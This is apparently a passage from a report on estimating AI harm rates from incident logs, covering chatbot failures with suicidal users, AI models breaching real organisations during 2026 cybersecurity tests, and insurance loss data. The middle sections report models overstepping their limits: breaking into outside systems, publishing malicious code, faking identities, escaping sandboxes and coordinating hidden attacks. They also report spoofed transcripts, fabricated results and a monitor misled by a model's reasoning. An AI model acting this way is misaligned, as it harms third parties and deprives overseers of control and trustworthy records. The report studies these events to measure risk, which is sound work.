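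| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Both 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database describe suicides. The twelve for 2025 include three reports of safety tests and three composite stories, one about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The search also produced an estimate of how many harmful events each entry describes. Two of the composite stories raised the 2025 total to between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two in 2024.

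The search procedure is not supposed to report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 has only two. The paper still cites the rise as consistent with its main estimate.

### Four million conversations, then twelve

The main estimate relies on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cites 800 million weekly users, so that share is about 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

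To get from ChatGPT to all chatbots in the US, Mengesha and colleagues multiply ChatGPT's weekly users by the US share of them, about 18%, and divide by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. For January 2024 that gives

$$\frac{140\text{ million}\times 0.18}{0.75}\approx 34\text{ million weekly users}.$$

At 0.15%, about 50,000 of them a week have a relevant conversation. By December 2025 the estimate of weekly users reaches 243 million.

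The last input is the share of responses that fail. The paper infers 60% up to July 2025, when it treats GPT-4o as the typical model, 20% for the first version of GPT-5 in August and September, and 8% for the updated GPT-5 from October. Filling in the missing months with straight lines gives roughly these figures:

| Period | Average weekly US users | Relevant conversations | Share failing | Failing conversations |
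|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55 million | 4.3 million | 60% | 2.6 million |
| January–July 2025 | 124 million | 5.6 million | 60% | 3.4 million |
| August–September 2025 | 191 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 228 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The published totals are about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million failed, and about 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million failed.

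On these inputs, failures peaked at about 660,000 in July 2025 and then fell to about 120,000 a month in the last quarter, below the 2024 monthly average. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that absolute harm is increasing, and the yearly total did rise from 2024 to 2025, but by the end of 2025 harm was lower than a year earlier. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

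### Test scores as failure rates

The weakest assumption is that chatbots fail as often in ordinary use as in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the tests as closer to a "worst case". The test conversations are typically very long ones that already contain bad responses from older models. The addendum describes the prevalence of undesired responses in sensitive situations as "extremely low" in live use, but gives no number. ABC7 News also treated a test result as the rate in live use when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

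OpenAI's self-harm tests give different failure rates for the August version of GPT-5: 23% on the evaluation in its October announcement and 12.6% in the self-harm intent category of its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

Evidence from real conversations is scarce and points in different directions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot built by a company that employs four of the paper's six authors. In tests on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's responses were potentially harmful. An audit of 20,000 real conversations found three in which a user disclosed self-injury and Ash offered no crisis help, or 0.38% of the 800 conversations that a language model had flagged. The test and the audit measured different things, so the ratio of their rates can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's live rates from its test scores.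 Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations, of which six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash offered help in all six, but a sample that small is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) implies a much higher failure rate. It examined 69 real messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, so they failed in about 44% by the monitoring question's definition. That is not far below the 60% assumed for GPT-4o, but conversations that feed delusions are not typical.

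### Which errors cancel

If live failure rates were one-fiftieth of the test rates in both years, the totals would be 48,000 and 80,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million, but the trend would be the same. An error in the 0.15% figure would not affect the trend either, provided the true share was constant. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, and the estimate applies it to 2024 and to every other company's chatbots. The figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than the question's "suicidal ideation or self-harm".

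The 60% failure rate assumed for GPT-4o affects the estimated change between 2024 and 2025 because it applies to all of 2024 but only part of 2025. The paper's inputs imply that the failure rate fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5. When clinicians compared the two models for OpenAI, the newer one gave 52% fewer undesired responses. If that reduction is right and the updated model fails 8% of the time, GPT-4o's rate was about 17%. The number of failures would then have risen 2.5-fold between the two years, and the rate per conversation would have dropped by only about a seventh. The later assumed fall, from 20% to 8%, is better supported. It is a 60% reduction, close to OpenAI's estimate that noncompliant responses to users at risk of self-harm fell by 65% after it introduced the update and other safeguards.

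The user numbers are also doubtful. The total of 243 million weekly users is almost equal to the 249 million US adults who use the internet, a figure the paper cites in another case. The total probably counts people who use several chatbots more than once, and web traffic is a rough guide to the number of users.

ChatGPT's failure rates may not apply to its competitors either. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised a simulated teenager's risk in their first reply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro later called a wish to escape through suicide a "desire for peace". The research organisation RAND compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that they mostly agreed on questions of very high or very low risk but varied on those in between, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). These differences mattered more in 2025, because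 ChatGPT's share of use had shrunk.

Nobody can extend the estimate to 2026 on the same basis. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements of 50% and 39% in two kinds of self-harm test, but it doesn't give a failure rate in live use or a new figure for the share of users affected.

### What the exposure figure changes

With the published totals, an analyst can divide the recorded entries by exposure and by estimated failures.

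| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated failures | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failures per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.56 |
| Entries per million relevant conversations | 0.5 | 1 | × 2 |
| Entries per million failures | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

The raw count of entries rose sixfold. Conversations tripled over the same period, so entries per conversation doubled, which would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous. But the company figures imply that failures per conversation fell by nearly half. The two results differ because the number of entries per failure rose 3.6-fold. Multiplying that rise by the growth in conversations and the change in the failure rate gives the recorded growth: $3.6\times3\times0.56\approx6$.

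The estimated 3.6-fold rise in entries per failure is imprecise. Given chance variation alone, counts of 2 and 12 are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a 33-fold rise. If the analyst keeps only the cases of individual people, the rise is 1.8-fold.

It is also not simply a change in the reporting probability, because the entries are not a random sample of the failures. Most of them concern deaths, injuries or people in acute danger, whereas the estimate counts bad responses whether or not anyone came to harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that risky responses to suicidal users came mainly from inattention to what the user had disclosed and from refusals to engage. In the 69 real cases, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, and they failed to discourage it more than four times as often.

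The cases in the news often involve teenagers and thousands of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Under the monitoring question, such a conversation counts the same as a single exchange in which a chatbot overlooks a remark. A loss model needs separate risk cells for the two, or at least a severity distribution that covers both. Multiplying 4 million failures by the average severity of the reported cases would greatly overstate the total.

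Mengesha and colleagues suggest a separate analysis for teenagers, but there is little data for one. OpenAI has reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. That average does not measure how many conversations concern self-harm.

### How sure the trend is

The method sorts trends into four classes. A harm is escalating if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and receding if both fall. It is mitigating if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and concentrating if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. Mengesha and colleagues give the trend in self-harm conversations a weight of 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

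These weights come from a simulation that draws each year's harm and exposure from lognormal distributions, with 95% of draws within a factor of 2 of the estimate for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A trend of less than about 5% in either direction counts as flat. With the published totals, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and is flat in 4%. The method then reduces the classifiable share to the difference between the percentages of draws that fall and rise, roughly 69%, and divides it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to those draws. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, lower than the simulated probability of about 82% that the failure rate fell.

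Both numbers depend on factors of uncertainty that the paper calls "roughly estimated". If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the largest class, at 49%. Better data allow a smaller factor, which raises the percentage for "mitigating". US companies must report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and the paper uses a factor of 1.1 for harm from those crashes. Crashes per mile fell by about as much as failures per conversation, but "mitigating" gets 91% for crashes.

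The rule is to abstain when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100 or experts cannot agree on a range. A question is also unclassifiable if the analyst cannot determine the trend in either harm or exposure.

Data on cyberattacks against large financial firms meet neither requirement. In figures collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations contributing data had changed between the two years, and no source separated attacks that used AI from the rest. Large firms also tend to deal with failed attacks internally, so nearly every incident in their data is a successful breach, and the number of attempts is unknown.

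The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. No one knows how many people saw a deepfake investment scam and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts are probably growing faster than losses, which would make the trend mitigating, but they abstain because they cannot quantify either.

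## A developer's own log: the unauthorised intrusions during cybersecurity tests in 2026

A developer records every run of its own tests, including the uneventful ones, so its log can supply both an event count and an exposure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published an unusual amount about its log after its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### What Anthropic searched and found

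The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, involving six runs:

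- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and obtained user data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security firm's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

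By then Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these events would probably not have entered any database.

Anthropic had not noticed either. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

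On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to give up the task and then entered a third party's machine. The July search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for outside investigators. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

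Anthropic asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's later publications on Anthropic deal with other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For now, the incident counts are based on Anthropic's own searches.

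### One count and several denominators

Seven runs ended in an intrusion, six of them in the July search. The rate depends on what the analyst divides by.

| Denominator | Size | Runs with an intrusion | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the September search | 481 million | 7 | 0.015 |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.76 |
| Runs in the July search | 141,006 | 6 | 43 |
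| Attack exercises with the internet open by mistake | Not published | 7 | Unknown |

The July rate is about 2,900 times the September rate, although the September count is higher. Counting incidents instead of runs would lower the rates by roughly another factor of two.

The September search covered non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents, helper copies that a model starts for part of a task. Most of these transcripts presumably involved no attack and no open route to the internet. Searching them made sense because an intrusion might have turned up somewhere unexpected, but they don't belong in the denominator of the intrusion rate. If Anthropic searched another 481 million harmless transcripts, the rate would halve even though the tests were no safer.

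An inflated denominator also makes the wrong rate look more certain. If the prior is equivalent to a million runs, the credibility weight on the log is 12% with 141,006 runs and 99.8% with 481 million. With the larger denominator, the prior, which might have corrected the error, has almost no influence.

The July denominator is closer to the true exposure, but it includes runs in which Claude may not have had internet access and leaves out the transcripts that Anthropic missed.

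A run was exposed if the model had an attack to carry out and internet access was open by mistake. None of the prompts in the four incidents limited where the model could look, which increased the danger. Exposure also grew during a run, because three of the four incidents began only after the model had failed against its intended target or lost it. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional target before it turned to the real company. A run in which the model solves the exercise within an hour has little exposure, but a count of runs gives it the same weight as the longest of the seven, which took about 34 hours.

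The rate would be better measured per hour of work with the internet open and the exercise unsolved. Anthropic could probably calculate those hours from its log, but it has not even published the number of runs in the misconfigured environments. The rate was 0.07% per run if there were 10,000 runs, and 0.7% if there were 1,000.

### The re-enactments

Anthropic also recreated the situation in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which is about 19,000 times the July rate. The two figures are compatible, because

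$$\text{rate per run}=P(\text{dangerous conditions})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{dangerous conditions}),$$

and the re-enactments only estimate the last factor. They held the dangerous conditions fixed. The model always had a realistic simulated internet, and the only solution to the exercise always lay outside the permitted scope.

Even as an estimate of that last factor, 82% is probably too high. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behaviour, and Anthropic says that a fixed environment would probably have produced lower rates. A run also counted as "severely harmful" if the model faked an identity or deceived a person, even without a break-in. In every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so we can't tell from this test how often it would do the same to targets it believed were real.

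The re-enactment rates do give a rough idea of how few dangerous runs the log might contain. They were 22% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for the released version of Opus 4.6. If those rates and the 82% applied to the real tests, the number of runs under dangerous conditions behind six of the seven intrusions would be about

$$\frac{4}{0.22}+\frac{1}{0.82}+\frac{1}{0.21}\approx 24.$$

Anthropic gives no rate for the internal research model, which caused the seventh. If the real rates were lower, the number of dangerous runs would be higher, perhaps in the hundreds, but still a tiny fraction of the 141,006 runs.

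Small changes in conditions also affected the models' behaviour when Anthropic replayed parts of the real transcripts with edits. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. When the internal research model was offered a way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. So a failure rate estimated under one prompt may be badly wrong under another.

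Replays can also improve severity estimates. Banks have no equivalent, because they can't rerun an embezzlement to see how else it might have ended. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The recorded harm was therefore probably smaller than the expected harm from a similar event.

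### Whether the count is complete

The July search found three of the four incidents now known. If each incident had the same chance of being found, this result is compatible with any detection probability between 19% and 99%. The September search found all four, which would rule out detection probabilities below about 40%. But Anthropic already knew about those four, so the result is weak evidence about incidents nobody knew of.

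The September search may also have missed some events, most likely those in which a model explained its conduct most convincingly. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The September search used a different procedure, but it also relied on Claude's judgement.

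Like a bank's loss database, the search also has a severity threshold, but not a numerical one. Anthropic says it found no other cases as severe as these four. In August it had reported that models exploited various faults in its internal test environments without compromising any outside system. An analyst counting near misses would have to include those cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

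Still, missed events distort the estimated rate less here than in public databases, where the reporting probability may be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. If the searches found only half of the intrusions, the true rate would be twice the estimate. That error is much smaller than the 2,900-fold difference between the denominators.

### Seven runs with one cause

All seven runs took place in one supplier's environments, which had internet access by mistake, so they were not independent. They might count as a single event under the Basel rule on common causes. Counting them as one event instead of seven barely changes the recorded harm but greatly changes the uncertainty.

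| Unit of counting | Count | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 5 |
| Incidents | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| Shared cause | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

An analyst who wants to keep the runs as the unit can correct for clustering. If groups of related failures arrive independently and group $j$ contains $k_j$ failures, the record carries about as much information as

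$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j k_j\right)^2}{\sum_j k_j^2}$$

independent failures. The four incidents contain 4, 1, 1 and 1 runs, so $n_{\text{eff}}=49/19\approx2.6$. The relative standard error rises from 38% for seven independent runs to 62%. If all seven belong to one group, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 and the relative error is 100%. In the gamma formula, the analyst multiplies both the event count and the exposure by $n_{\text{eff}}/7$. This leaves the rate in the log unchanged but gives it less weight against the prior.

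The right way to group the incidents depends on the question. Four is a fair count of how often an open connection led to an intrusion, because the incidents had different triggers, such as a fictional company with a real namesake or a target that went offline. For the question of how often a connection is left open, the log contains only one known cause that led to intrusions.

It would be better to model the two steps separately, estimating first how often a test environment has a containment failure and then how many runs go wrong before somebody notices. The exposure is the number of environments for the first step and the time that exposed runs spend working for the second. This separation also shows the effect of monitoring. The first known intrusion was in January, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. A monitor that had caught the January run would have prevented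 the other six, even if the misconfiguration was just as likely.

### How much old data is worth

Anthropic's log covers several models, and their failure rates differ greatly. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 33% of re-enacted exercises, against 82% for Mythos 5. The improvement was larger in another simulation, where models could not complete a task without probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Attempts to cross the boundary fell from 59% to 0%.

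A common remedy for a changing rate is to discount old data. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the two-source estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\alpha+\sum_i\delta^{a_i}N_i}{1/\beta+\sum_i\delta^{a_i}V_i},$$

where $N_i$ and $V_i$ are the events and exposure from period $i$, and $a_i$ is the age of that period. The newest period has age 0 and full weight. If $\delta=1$, every period counts fully, and if $\delta=0$, only the newest one counts. With equal exposure in each period, a factor of 0.5 limits the whole past record to the weight of two periods.

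Discounting works if the rate drifts gradually. The re-enactments can be used to check this by treating each model as one period. In the order Anthropic lists them, eight models took severely harmful actions in 21%, 27%, 22%, 39%, 82%, 12%, 31% and 33% of runs. The table shows a forecast for each of the last four models based on the models before it, assuming equal exposure and a negligible prior.

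| Model | All earlier models equally ($\delta=1$) | $\delta=0.5$ | Previous model only ($\delta=0$) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 27% | 32% | 39% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 38% | 58% | 82% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 34% | 34% | 12% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 33% | 31% | 33% |

On average, the forecasts are wrong by 21 percentage points without discounting, 25 with a discount factor of 0.5, and 34 when they use only the previous model. Four forecasts are too few to show whether discounting helps, and the list mixes different lines of models. But no value of $\delta$ would have predicted Mythos 5's rate, because the rate jumped.

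Anthropic thinks one training decision probably contributed to the jump, though it has not found a definitive root cause. It had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. Such decisions are hard to infer from a model's age.

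An alternative is to treat successive models as the 2007 method treats the firms in an industry, as independent draws from one gamma distribution. The eight rates have a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, which gives a shape $\alpha$ of about 2.5 after subtracting the sampling error. However many runs the old models have completed, their record then carries only as much weight as about two and a half events in predicting the next model. This figure is rough because it comes from eight simulated rates, and one outlier accounts for most of their spread. It still reflects the uncertainty about a new model better than a prior that takes its apparent precision from 481 million transcripts.

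New controls also change the rate, and the date of the change is known. After the July incidents, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time. It also asked outside testers to state the permitted scope in every prompt and to check before each test that the environment is sealed. An analyst could give all runs from before these changes the same reduced weight. In an invented example, a log has seven intrusions in 100,000 runs before the changes and none in 20,000 afterwards. The estimate is 58 intrusions per million runs if the old runs get full weight, and 23 per million if they get 10% weight. If they get no weight, the data contain no intrusions and the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The choice of weight is again a judgement, although replays with and without the new controls could inform it.

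### Whether other developers' incidents can be pooled

Models from other developers also reached outside systems in 2026. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Google was the last to disclose its case. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at all four companies as one issue and had informed the companies in late July. The incidents may therefore be less useful as external data for an industry prior than their number suggests.

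Irregular's chief executive later confirmed that a configuration error was the cause (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*). An analyst who fitted a prior to the four companies as if they were independent would count this error four times and overestimate how alike the companies are, because they shared a supplier. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases into a single entry of its incident monitor, which, unusually for a public database, matches the banking rule.

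Even the number of affected developers is uncertain. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the company mentioned only "a few interactions" with its environments.

The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July had a different cause. Its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a closed test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. noze's summary of the investigation, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200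 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack.

These agents influenced one another, whereas each of Anthropic's seven runs involved a single model working alone. OpenAI had one incident with 700 agents and Anthropic had four with seven in total, so which developer has the higher count depends on whether an analyst counts agents or incidents. According to noze, the investigators also classified 7% of the transcripts they examined as spoofed, so a developer cannot assume that its log accurately records what its agents did.

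The two companies' models may also not be comparable. Anthropic tested eight production Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried it out. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for high scores did so in 38% of runs. Training can evidently change this rate a lot, so it is risky to apply one developer's rate to another's models.

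The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs, agents used this access to act against real systems and people beyond their task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos 5, created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The exposure is easier to define here, since every run with internet access was exposed. But a rate from these tests would not apply to closed environments, because it leaves out the chance that containment fails.

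An industry prior also needs data from organisations that found no intrusions. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A count of zero is useful only with the number of runs in which an intrusion was possible. Zero events in 10,000 such runs would put the rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, while zero in 100 runs would only put it below about 3%.

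These cases support at most a prior for a broader event, in which a test leads to an intrusion into a real system through one distinct failure. The record contains three such failures: Irregular's misconfiguration, the escape at OpenAI and AISI's open access. If ten organisations had run comparable tests for a year, the rate would be 0.3 per organisation per year, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.88. Ten is an assumption, and a better figure would require a list of everyone who runs such tests.

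A more systematic source would resemble the banks' ORX consortium. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was a step in that direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These range from sandbox escapes to fabricated results, so an analyst would have to sort them into risk cells and obtain a separate exposure for each cell before adding them to the summer's intrusions.

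## Shared loss data from insurers and mandatory reports

Banks could estimate an industry prior from the losses they pool through ORX, but frontier AI has no similar shared record of losses. Insurers might create one, since they see what failures cost their customers. Governments can also order developers to report serious incidents.

### Incidents measured against usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) sets out what insurers would need in order to cover AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit from a larger market. The co-authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim, include staff of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

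AIUC wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It built one index for incidents and one for usage, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's moderation figures, which combine notices received under an EU law, the company's own removals of content and its reports to a US child-protection centre
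- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and for reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative AI, of which AIUC found 173 filed between 2023 and 2025.

The usage index averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on model access, which has double weight.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, equivalent to growth of about 94% and 339% a year. Trout and colleagues round these rates to 100% and 350%. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years.

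AIUC then recalculated the ratio nine times, leaving out a different series each time. The ratio fell every time, to between 11.2% of its 2023 level (without ChatGPT users) and 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database). It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception was the version without the database and the lawsuits, in which the incident index rose to 145.8 because only the two companies' figures remained, and these are largely missing for 2023.

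The missing data seem to affect the main result too. Without the AI Incident Database, the incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94. Trout and colleagues describe the index as a simple average, but if four series average 3.77, removing one can raise the average to at most 5.03, because no series can be negative. The way they handled gaps in the data presumably explains the larger rise. For example, Anthropic reported nothing to the child-protection centre in 2023, so its later figures can't be expressed as multiples of its 2023 figure.

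Their direct comparisons between single series are easier to interpret:

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19.3-fold | 20% |
| AI Incident Database entries and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 88% |

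Only the last row compares incidents and usage at the same company. The ratio in that row fell by about 12% in one year, while the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI invested more in detection and so found more violations. They may be right, but a company's detection systems can grow with its traffic, while the volunteers who supply most entries in the AI Incident Database cannot read 25 times as much news.

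Dividing a recorded count by usage adjusts for exposure but not for the probability that a failure is reported. The ratio would therefore fall by 80% if models failed 80% less often, or if the failure rate stayed the same and the reporting probability fell by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing and outweighs the effect of greater media attention, which weakens their conclusion that the technology is becoming more reliable.

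They acknowledge other weaknesses. The incident index mixes harms that occurred, misuse that a company stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses, so it cannot supply a value for $\lambda$, only a factor for adjusting old data. If a developer logged 10 failures per million sessions in 2023, the estimate for 2025 would be 2 per million, or between 1.1 and 3.1 with one series left out.

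### What AI failures have cost

Public databases rarely record costs, so most of the known amounts come from court cases. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing, and the sums in the cases they cite do increase. The first two amounts below are from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

| Case | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
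| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | $812 | Payment to the customer |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, false legal citations | $5,000 | Court sanction |
| Wolf River Electric's suit over false statements in Google's AI search | Tens of millions | Contracts the company says it lost |
| Wrongful-death suits against chatbot developers | Millions to tens of millions each | Forecast of possible settlements |
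| Copyright suits over training data | Billions | Size of the cases |

An analyst could not fit one severity distribution to this list, because the first two amounts are final, the third is an allegation and the fourth is a forecast. The copyright suits also belong in a different risk cell from failures that occur when the models are used, because they concern how developers trained the models.

The largest loss on record also tends to grow when there are more losses, even if the severity distribution stays the same. For losses with a Pareto tail of index $\gamma$, the typical largest of $n$ losses is proportional to $n^{1/\gamma}$. If the number of incidents rises 3.77-fold, as in AIUC's index, the typical largest loss grows about 3.8-fold when $\gamma=1$ and 6.7-fold when $\gamma=0.7$.

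The increase from $812 to, say, $20 million is about 25,000-fold, far more than this effect could explain. But the Air Canada case became famous for its ruling, and nobody has shown that it was the largest loss of its year. Companies now let agents move money and change production systems, which is good reason to expect larger losses, but the amounts on record are too few and too different from one another to confirm an increase.

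Insurers' claims files ought to be a better source, since every paid claim has an amount. But Michael Daum, head of cyber claims at the insurer Allianz Commercial, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* that confirmed AI losses remain few. AI nevertheless rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026 in Allianz's survey of the business risks that companies worry about most. Daum describes a large grey area in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it.

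Policy wording adds to the difficulty. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistake under such a policy may record it as an ordinary software error. Many disputes also end in private settlements, often years after the event.

Xu and colleagues propose a method for pricing insurance of single agent tasks. To check that their categories of loss were realistic, they turned to a neighbouring field and compared the categories with 10,037 cyber incidents from the public VERIS Community Database. All but one incident fitted at least one category. About 93% involved exposure of private or secret data, and 27% involved disruption of operations.

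The near-perfect match is weak evidence, because broad categories will fit almost anything. Xu and colleagues do not infer from it how often AI agents cause claims, since agents may not fail in the same proportions as other computer systems. They also note that no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet.

The paper uses 31 public events, 28 of them with a dollar amount, to check that its assumed losses are of a plausible size. It lists 14 of the events, and only the two smallest, Air Canada and *Mata*, involve a language model or chatbot. The rest are mostly data breaches and outages. The largest loss listed is $2.3 billion, from the cyberattack on the US payment processor Change Healthcare.

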